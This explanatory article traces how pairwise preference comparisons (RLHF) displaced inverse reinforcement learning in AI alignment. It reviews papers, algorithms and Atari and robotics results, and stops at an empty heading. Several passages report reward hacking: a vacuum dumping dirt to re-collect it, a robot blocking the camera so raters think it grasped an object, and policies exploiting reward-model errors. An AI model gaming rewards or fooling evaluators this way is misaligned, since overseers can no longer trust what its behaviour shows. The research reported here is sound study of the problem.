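# Why preference comparisons displaced inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations in AI alignment

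## Two ways to learn a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and learning from pairwise comparisons are two methods for estimating what people want a machine to do. IRL starts with demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour, and infers an objective that would explain them. In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two pieces of machine behaviour and picks the better one. Before 2017, IRL was the leading technical proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Practitioners then moved to comparisons, and the resulting technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in training large language models.

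Both methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program chooses each action using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of observations and actions. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and the complete response. The reward function scores behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. In the standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, the environment has a set of states, the agent has a set of actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state follows each action. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, usually with rewards discounted by a constant factor for each step of delay.

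All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving to show why this is hard. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state the weights. They wrote that, in practice, engineers tweaked the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

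A reward that leaves something out can also fail badly. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for the dirt it picks up, does best by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Rewarding a clean floor instead easily corrects that mistake. But *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that such patches do not solve the problem for very capable systems. A patch blocks one way of getting a high score, but the system still maximizes the same flawed quantity and turns to the most similar method that still works.

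### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

People who cannot state the reward for driving can still drive. The most direct way to use that ability is behaviour cloning, which records what an expert did in each state and uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the same action, without a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward. Behaviour cloning and IRL are both forms of imitation learning and use the same data, but they have fared quite differently in alignment.

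The argument for inferring a reward from demonstrations, instead of copying the behavior directly, is that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) observed that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in the effects of actions, will probably make a copied policy unusable. The reward function still applies after the change, and at most needs to be extended to any new states.

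Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into an algorithm. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and totals how often that policy meets each feature. It then searches for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, and trains a new policy on those weights. It adds this policy to the list and repeats the process until the margin has almost vanished. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an alignment proposal on the website Arbital, treats the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the imitators, which is close to what the mathematics guarantees. The algorithm ends with a policy, or a random mixture of policies, whose feature totals nearly match the expert's. It therefore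 performs about as well as the expert under any weights on those features, including the true ones, even if the algorithm found the wrong weights.

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried reward. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrated trajectories. A copying rule, which repeated the expert's action in any recorded state and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison somewhat favoured IRL, which had the 64 regions as features and an exact solver with a model of the grid, while the copying rule had only the recorded actions. Two other copying rules used the regions but never reached the expert's level, because a single fixed behaviour for each region is too crude. In a second test, one of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm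 reproduced all five recognizably. The inferred weight on collisions was positive (0.23) for the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible and negative (−0.08) for the careful style.

Safety researchers before 2017 had their own reasons to want such a method. Human values in general are much harder to specify than driving. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted how difficult it would be to write a utility function that covers a whole body of law, and named IRL as an approach that might be viable. Their article was the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. Soares compared the problem to computer vision, where nobody can write down what a cat looks like but a trained system can recognize one. IRL also promised to use evidence that people produce all the time, including evidence of wishes they would describe badly. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind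 much of this work, often illustrated that problem with King Midas. In Kumar's (2016) profile, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, he treats what people ask for as evidence of what they want, which a robot should weigh against what it has seen them do. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $342,727 grant for his project, whose technical core was a cooperative extension of IRL. The funder Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI, and listed value alignment through methods such as IRL first among possible research topics.

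Real demonstrators are not optimal, however, and many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by treating behaviour as random. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrators' average feature counts. Many distributions do, and from these they took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference beyond what the counts require. Under that distribution the probability of a trajectory ξ depends on its reward r(ξ) alone, at least where actions have predictable effects:

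P(ξ demonstrated) = exp r(ξ) / Σ exp r(ξ′), with the sum running over all possible trajectories ξ′.

Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The denominator, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one, but calculating it takes a great deal of computation when trajectories are long. Fitting the reward is simple in principle. A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrators encounter it more often than the model predicts, and down if they encounter it less often.

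Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. For trips the model had not seen, the most likely route from start to destination under the fitted reward shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 percent for a model that picked the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the best of the other IRL models. To save computing time, the researchers summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every possible path.

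### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning came after IRL but before the 2017 turn. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In some versions, the comparisons train the policy directly. The version that alignment researchers adopted first uses them to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for a trajectory. A person (or, in later work, an AI) chooses between two of the policy's trajectories, and training adjusts the reward model to score the chosen one higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward model's scores. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, separating the two lets developers train the reward model with standard supervised learning and evaluate it on its own, and the policy can keep training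 on episodes that nobody has labelled.

To train a reward model, one has to assume something about how rewards lead to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 article on paired comparisons:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp r(ξ₁) / [exp r(ξ₁) + exp r(ξ₂)].

If we divide the numerator and denominator by exp r(ξ₁), the right-hand side becomes 1 / (1 + exp[r(ξ₂) − r(ξ₁)]), the logistic function of r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂). The probability therefore depends only on the difference in reward. When the rewards are equal, the person picks each option half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

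### Both as choices from a set

The Bradley–Terry formula is the maximum-entropy formula with two terms in the denominator. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general theory of feedback on this resemblance. In this theory, a person giving any kind of feedback chooses an option from a "choice set", and a "grounding function" translates each option into robot behaviour. The person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the reward of the corresponding trajectory and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The choice is random at β = 0, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

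The grounding function matters for less obvious kinds of feedback. Someone who presses a robot's off switch, for example, has chosen a trajectory that halts at that moment over the one the robot was about to complete. For demonstrations and comparisons the options already are trajectories, so nothing needs translating, and the whole difference lies in the choice set. With β set to 1:

| | Demonstration | Pairwise comparison |
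|---|---|---|
| Choice set | Implicit: every trajectory the person could have produced | Explicit: the two trajectories on display |
| Probability of choosing ξ | exp r(ξ) / sum of exp r over all trajectories | exp r(ξ) / [exp r(ξ) + exp r(ξ′)] |
| What follows if the person never errs | r(ξ) is at least as high as the reward of every other trajectory | r(ξ) is at least as high as r(ξ′) |

The last row shows why a demonstration can rule out so many more reward functions. If an agent chooses between two actions twenty times in a row, there are 1,048,576 possible trajectories. A faultless demonstration shows that its trajectory earns at least as much reward as each of the other 1,048,575, whereas a comparison ranks only two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues drew the same contrast in a small grid world, where a robot has to reach a goal and a rug lies near its path. They compared a route over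 the rug with a route around it, both ending at the goal. A preference for the route around the rug eliminated every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but left open whether reaching the goal is good at all. A demonstration of that route also showed that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped short of it.

Suppose there are only three trajectories, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A person demonstrates A with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, B with probability 0.24 and C with probability 0.09. When comparing A with B, the same person picks A with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. This probability is higher only because the denominator no longer includes C, so it does not mean that the comparison is more informative.

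To see how much each observation reveals, suppose that a learner knows the three rewards are 2, 1 and 0 but has no idea which belongs to which trajectory. Six assignments are possible, and each trajectory is the best one in two of them. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Observation | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Person demonstrates A | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
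| Person prefers A to B | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Person prefers A to B, then A to C | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The demonstration counts against both B and C. The single comparison counts against B slightly more strongly than the demonstration does, but provides no evidence about C. If the learner also gets a comparison with C, the two comparisons together provide more evidence than the one demonstration, as long as the person's errors in the two choices are independent. Two comparisons are enough here because there are only two alternatives. With a million trajectories, no one could make all the comparisons.

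Jeon and colleagues also had a simulated learner choose which kind of feedback to request by calculating which should reveal the most about the reward. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning a reward that was already roughly right.

These calculations all assume that the learner has the right choice set, but nobody observes the choice set behind a demonstration. Suppose that trajectory A takes a skill the person lacks, so they can choose only between B and C, and they demonstrate B with probability 0.73. A learner that treats all three as available will infer from a demonstration of B that B is probably the best, and will assign a probability of 0.17 to A being the best. Further demonstrations from the same person increase the error. B appears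 most often, C sometimes and A never, so the learner becomes steadily more certain that A is the worst of the three. The taxi study's class of reasonably good routes was also an assumption about the choice set, though probably a harmless one, since the drivers knew the city. With a comparison, the designer knows the alternatives, and a person who cannot perform A can still look at A and B side by side and prefer A.

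## The 2017 experiment with pairwise comparisons

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind announced that they had trained simulated robots and video game agents using people's pairwise comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) addressed tasks in which a person can recognize the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. The paper's example was a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. People have no natural way to steer such a robot through a task, so they cannot provide the demonstrations that IRL and behaviour cloning need. The researchers also wanted a method that non-experts could use, that worked on large problems and that took little of people's time.

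Paul Christiano, the first author, had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate an AI system's actions and then train the system to produce actions they rate highly. By his later account, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought this impractical because human evaluations are expensive, and so took little interest in its deeper difficulties, such as what to do when people cannot judge the consequences of an action. Christiano hoped to address those difficulties with more ambitious schemes such as iterated amplification, in which people evaluate a system with the help of other AI systems. These schemes also depend on expensive feedback, so another reason for the experiment was to get the simple method working first. He considered having a program generate the feedback, but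 his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

Christiano had already sketched the approach in an earlier essay on Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, using a question-answering system as his example. Developers could collect a database of human answers and reuse it for every system they train. But training on those answers forces each system to answer the way a human would, and gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. If people score the system's own answers instead, the scores are of little use for training any other system, and people have to keep scoring as the answers change. Christiano suggested training a second system alongside the first to predict people's ratings and do most of the scoring. He was unsure whether it should predict absolute scores or comparisons. Comparisons would let people become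 stricter as the system improved without having to revise old scores.

Amodei had broader reasons for the experiments. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a July interview, he thought researchers had put most of their effort into systems that predict and act, and far less into giving them complex goals. He considered it dangerous for progress on prediction and action to get far ahead of progress on goals, and gave the comparison experiments as an example of the work he wanted to see.

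### Earlier work with comparisons

The basic method was already five years old in 2017. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics, where an engineer knows what the whole group of robots should do but doesn't know what reward to give each one and cannot demonstrate the behaviour. The program shows an expert one complete trajectory at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program describes each trajectory by the share of time the robot spends in various situations, which it identifies by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. It then fits a weight to each situation so that the weighted sums agree with the expert's answers, and uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next policy to show. Akrour and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered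 car up a hill and setting the dose of a cancer drug over twelve months.

In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced complete trajectories with short ones, some only ten steps long, which they thought easier for an expert to assess. They too argued that an expert may recognize good behaviour without being able to produce it. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, and the expert prefers the one closer to what an ideal policy would have done. In their experiments the expert was again a program. On the car problem, choosing pairs at random took more than 500 comparisons to match what their best selection rule achieved with 50, but on two of their four test problems careful selection helped only slightly.

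Christiano and colleagues took the overall design from the first of these papers and the short clips from the second, and adapted both to much harder tasks. Akrour's group had assumed that the reward was linear in a set of features, and Wilson's group had assumed the same of the policy. The 2017 team used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and in the Atari games both networks took screen images as input. The two clips in a comparison could start from different states, because a designer usually cannot reset a complex environment to an arbitrary state. Most of the answers came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

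Some earlier experiments had also used feedback from real people, but in several of them the agent learned only while a trainer was watching. This is impractical for an Atari game, which can take thousands of hours of play to learn. A reward model lets the agent keep learning when no one is watching.

### How the algorithm works

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise predicted reward. In the second, a program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the person's answers. Changes in the reward model change the policy's behaviour, which produces new clips to compare. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) estimated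 that a person has to review only about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model, written r̂, scores every moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores is the clip's total. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two totals into P̂, the predicted probability of each choice.

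Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly these probabilities fit the answers:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) log P̂(clip 2 preferred)].

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 0, so that the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 is 0.88. The comparison then adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chooses clip 1 and 2.13 if the person chooses clip 2. In the second case, training raises the scores in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. Although nobody labels individual moments, the same network scores every moment of every clip, so with enough comparisons it can learn which moments made people prefer the clips they chose.

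Christiano and colleagues changed this basic scheme in several ways, one of which was to allow for rater error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people almost never choose a clip that is far worse. If the totals differ by 10, for example, they choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so the team assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 P̂ + 0.05, which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. In the same example, a wrong answer then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the reward model much less.

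They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs to get the reward. They used the same ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, predicted the answer for each pair with all three models, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had tried to do.

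The timing of the comparisons also matters, because the reward model has to be reasonably good from the start and keep up with a changing policy. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy that moved at random. The rest came during training, at a decreasing rate. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence.

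### How well it worked

The main experiments used tasks that already have a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used only to measure its performance. They also removed other clues to the reward. Many simulated robotics tasks end when the robot falls over, which would reveal that falling matters, so the researchers let these episodes continue. In the Atari games, they covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle. They compared human feedback with reinforcement learning on the true reward and with "synthetic" labels from a program that always picks the clip with more true reward.

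The eight robotics tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "Ant" walk. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, human answers clearly outperformed synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, and so guides the policy earlier. In the conference version, they added that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or from a setting that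 encourages exploration.

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. These usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to reinforcement learning on the true reward. Training with synthetic labels also came near that level in Seaquest and Qbert, but more slowly. It never reached that level in Space Invaders or Breakout, although the policy improved considerably in both.

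The Qbert policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout, which is blunter than the paper's account of Breakout. Human feedback did best in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so earns little reward, but the raters also gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead. The resulting policy beat one trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the game's own reward, and Leike and colleagues described its performance as superhuman.

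Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages of three or five. This is a weakness because training of this kind is erratic. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) described an independent attempt to repeat the work, a side project that took eight months. The reimplementation eventually learned to beat the computer at Pong every time. But when Rahtz reran a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had seemed fine succeeded in only one run out of three. Luck could therefore explain much of the result for any single game in the 2017 paper, but it is less likely to explain good results on most of fifteen tasks.

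The raters also received specific guidance on what to prefer. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Atari raters first played the game for five minutes and received a short list of good and bad events. In two of the robotics tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short. The experiments therefore tested how well people can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words, which is more modest than discovering wishes they cannot express.

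The team came closer to that with three behaviours for which the environments supply no reward:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Lands upright and repeats the flip consistently |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
| Car in Enduro stays level with other cars instead of passing them | About 1,300 | Keeps level for much of the game, but changes of background confuse it |

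The authors gave all of this feedback themselves, by watching videos of the results. The backflip became the best-known result, and it illustrates the argument about demonstrations well, because most people can tell whether a one-legged robot has done a backflip but few could work its joints to produce one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person gave less than an hour of feedback. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip than the feedback had. The paper's claim that it was unclear how to write a reward for these behaviours was therefore too strong, at least for the backflip.

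Human raters can mistake bad behaviour for good. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. Raters rewarded this because the robot appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

### Which parts mattered

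Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. These tests used synthetic labels, 700 for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each game, so they did not measure how the changes would affect human raters.

The most revealing test collected all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons came from a policy that behaved quite differently from the later one, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them. Leike and colleagues explained that once the feedback stops, the policy keeps reaching situations that no one has judged, where the reward model can predict too much reward. Reinforcement learning then steers the policy toward those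 errors.

This makes comparisons less convenient than they first appear. People can usually record a set of demonstrations once and reuse it. In these experiments the comparisons had to come from the current policy's behaviour, so somebody had to be available while it trained. *Efficient feedback* had predicted this difficulty for any method based on judging a system's own output.

The team also tested comparisons against numerical scores. They used comparisons mainly because people gave much more consistent answers that way. In the synthetic tests, where consistency was not an issue, the reward model learned either from comparisons or from the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because reward sizes vary so much there that exact totals are hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had already reduced each reward to roughly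 its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Clips were far more useful than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a short one, though less per frame. Raters need a moment to understand a scene, so shortening clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any of their time. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) gave another reason to show clips: when a body is unfamiliar, people find it hard to say whether a single action is good, but they can judge what a sequence of actions achieves.

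Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful. In some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random, whereas Wilson's group had found a tenfold saving on the car problem. Little of the 2017 result can therefore be due to how the questions were chosen. Most of the saving came from the reward model, which turned a few thousand judgments into a reward for millions of steps.

### The missing comparison with IRL

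Christiano and colleagues did not compare their method with IRL or behaviour cloning. This is understandable for the backflip, which had no demonstrations to learn from. But people can play Atari games, and the paper cited recent versions of IRL and imitation learning that used deep networks. The experiments showed that pairwise comparisons were practical for tasks of this size, but not whether demonstrations would have worked better or worse on the tasks that people can perform.

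In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had compared their preference-based method, APRIL, with Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm, and IRL learned in fewer rounds. It found an optimal policy in the second round on the cancer problem and after an average of seven rounds on the car problem. APRIL took fifteen rounds on both. However, IRL received a complete expert trajectory at the start, while APRIL received a single yes-or-no answer in each round. One demonstration was therefore about as useful as fifteen answers. Which takes less human effort depends on how hard the demonstration is to produce, and here it took none, because the expert was simulated. The problems were also tiny by 2017 standards, so the result is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on Atari.

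Researchers could also use both sources of evidence together. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined expert demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The 2017 paper itself described its method as a special case of cooperative IRL, the extension at the centre of Russell's research project, in which a person and a robot both act to maximize a reward that only the person knows. In the 2017 version, the person can only say which clip is better.

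## What demonstrations and comparisons cost

One explanation for the move to comparisons is that demonstrations take too much time and skill. Comparisons are usually quicker to give and need less skill, but the total effort also depends on how much the learner gains from each hour of a person's work. An hour of demonstrations often teaches more, especially early in training.

### Judging and doing

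In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general case for judgments. They assumed that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They gave an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. One exception they gave is a yes-or-no question, whose answer may be no easier to judge than to produce unless the user also wants an explanation.

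Demonstrations leave credit assignment to the human. This is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to success, and it is part of what makes a task hard to perform. Someone who demonstrates good play in the board game Go has to know which moves win games. A judge only has to see who won, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then does the credit assignment.

Leike and colleagues had two objections specific to IRL. First, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Extra assumptions, such as that the person is fully rational and the agent can choose which tasks to watch, solve this only in special cases. Second, IRL assumes that people act to maximize their reward directly, even when this is an inefficient way to communicate. For example, someone who wants coffee at 8 every morning can say so in one sentence, which is much easier than making coffee at 8 for several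 days while a robot watches.

The coffee example is a good argument about the effort demonstrations require, but it applies to comparisons too. Choosing between pairs of clips of a robot making coffee is a slow way to express a wish that the person could state in one sentence. Cooperative IRL was a response to the same problem, since it lets the person act in order to inform the robot.

Leike and colleagues had broader caveats about imitation. Demonstrations might be much more expensive to collect than feedback, because experts have to supply them, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. But Leike and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether imitation would need more or less data than reward modelling. Their other caveats were not about cost. People's actions may reveal little of their thinking, for example when someone solves a problem by noticing an analogy with a different one.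 A learned reward might carry over to new situations better than copied behaviour does. And a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. They still thought imitation might produce useful research assistants.

Judging can also take a lot of time. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, where the user would have to read a whole book to make a single judgment. The paper suggests training other agents to help, for instance by summarizing the plot and checking the grammar.

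### Seconds, dollars and bits

In the 2017 experiment, contractors answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. A day of computing to train the Atari policy cost about $25. Because labour and computing costs were already comparable, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further.

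The price was this low because the clips were short. For clips longer than a second or two, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which people needed about three minutes for each evaluation of text, about fifty times as long as a comparison took in the 2017 experiment. At $15 an hour, each evaluation would cost $0.75.

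A comparison also carries little information. Leaving ties aside, a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and less if the rater makes mistakes or the answer was predictable. In their Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 comparisons an hour and found that people mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of them. A comparison conveys at most 0.71 bits at a 5 percent error rate and 0.53 bits at 10 percent. An hour of work therefore yields at most about 400 to 540 bits, which agrees with their own estimate of a few hundred.

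By the same calculation, an hour of demonstrations can carry up to 225,000 bits, several hundred times as much as an hour of comparisons. An Atari player in this study chose among 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, and each choice can carry up to 4.17 bits.

Most of the bits in a demonstration have nothing to do with the reward. Players often hold the joystick in one direction for a while, which makes the next action easy to predict, and much of the remaining variation comes from habit and reaction time. A comparison yields fewer bits, but all of them are about which behaviour the person prefers. Counting bits therefore overstates the advantage of demonstrations, and the only way to find out how useful they are is to train on both.

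### Nine Atari games with both kinds of feedback

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to doing this in the early years. They used nine Atari games, including Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are notoriously hard to explore. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game for an earlier study. The program first trained a policy to copy these recordings, then continued with reinforcement learning and comparisons, much as in the 2017 experiment. The demonstrations stayed in the policy's training data throughout.

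The researchers compared four versions of the training:

- imitation of the demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning
- comparisons alone
- demonstrations and comparisons together
- demonstrations and comparisons, plus automatic labels. For these, the program paired clips from the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one, without asking anybody.

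The team ran each version that used comparisons with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score gave the answers, so the team could repeat each experiment three times. The demonstrations made a large difference in four games and little or none in most of the others. The playing times below are calculated from the number of recorded actions.

| Game | Demonstrations (minutes of play) | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
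|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | No progress without them |
| Private Eye | 12 | No progress without them |
| Hero | 37 | Large gain; without them, extra comparisons did not help |
| Qbert | 84 | Large gain; 1,133 comparisons with them beat 6,800 without |
| BeamRider | 43 | No significant difference |
| Breakout | 12 | No significant difference |
| Pong | 20 | No significant difference |
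| Seaquest | 64 | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | 47 | Harmful, because the expert played relatively poorly |

The failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye show that comparisons have a limit besides their price. A policy that explores these games at random almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so in most pairs neither clip shows any progress. The rater can only choose among things the policy already does. A demonstration shows the policy parts of the game it would not have found by itself.

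Ibarz and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The demonstrations for all nine games total about 5.6 hours of play, whereas 6,800 comparisons for a single game take about nine hours. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually one episode, improved the results significantly in the games where demonstrations mattered. Demonstrating these games took little time but required skill, and the playing time leaves out the practice that made the tester an expert. The contractors who gave comparisons in some of the runs had no experience of reinforcement learning and judged only what they saw in the clips.

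Demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation in all eight games other than Private Eye, and in six of them did so even with the fewest comparisons. The paper's abstract reports only seven wins. In Private Eye, comparisons made the imitating policy much worse unless the program also added automatic labels.

This is good evidence against pure copying, but the baseline was not IRL. The imitating policy never practised the game, and earlier research had found that such policies do badly on most Atari games. With IRL, it would have practised using a reward inferred from the same recordings. The automatic labels come close to this, because they train the reward model to score the expert's play above the policy's own. Ibarz and colleagues noted that this is closely related to an existing form of IRL. The labels improved the results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, so some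 of the imitation baseline's weakness probably came from copying rather than from the demonstrations. They worsened the results in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

Real raters also did clearly worse than the scoring program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They did about as well in most games and better only in BeamRider. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the policy became passive. The price per comparison does not account for such mistakes.

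Researchers may also need to collect new comparisons each time they train a policy. The researchers tested whether a finished reward model could be reused by taking the model from the most successful run for each game, freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than the policies that had trained alongside a changing reward model, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did far worse. The policy exploited the model's errors, as the 2017 team had warned could happen without new feedback, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. For these three games, nine hours of comparisons would train one policy but would not produce a reward function that is safe to reuse, whereas the demonstrations had already been reused from an earlier study.

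### Demonstrating with robots and cars

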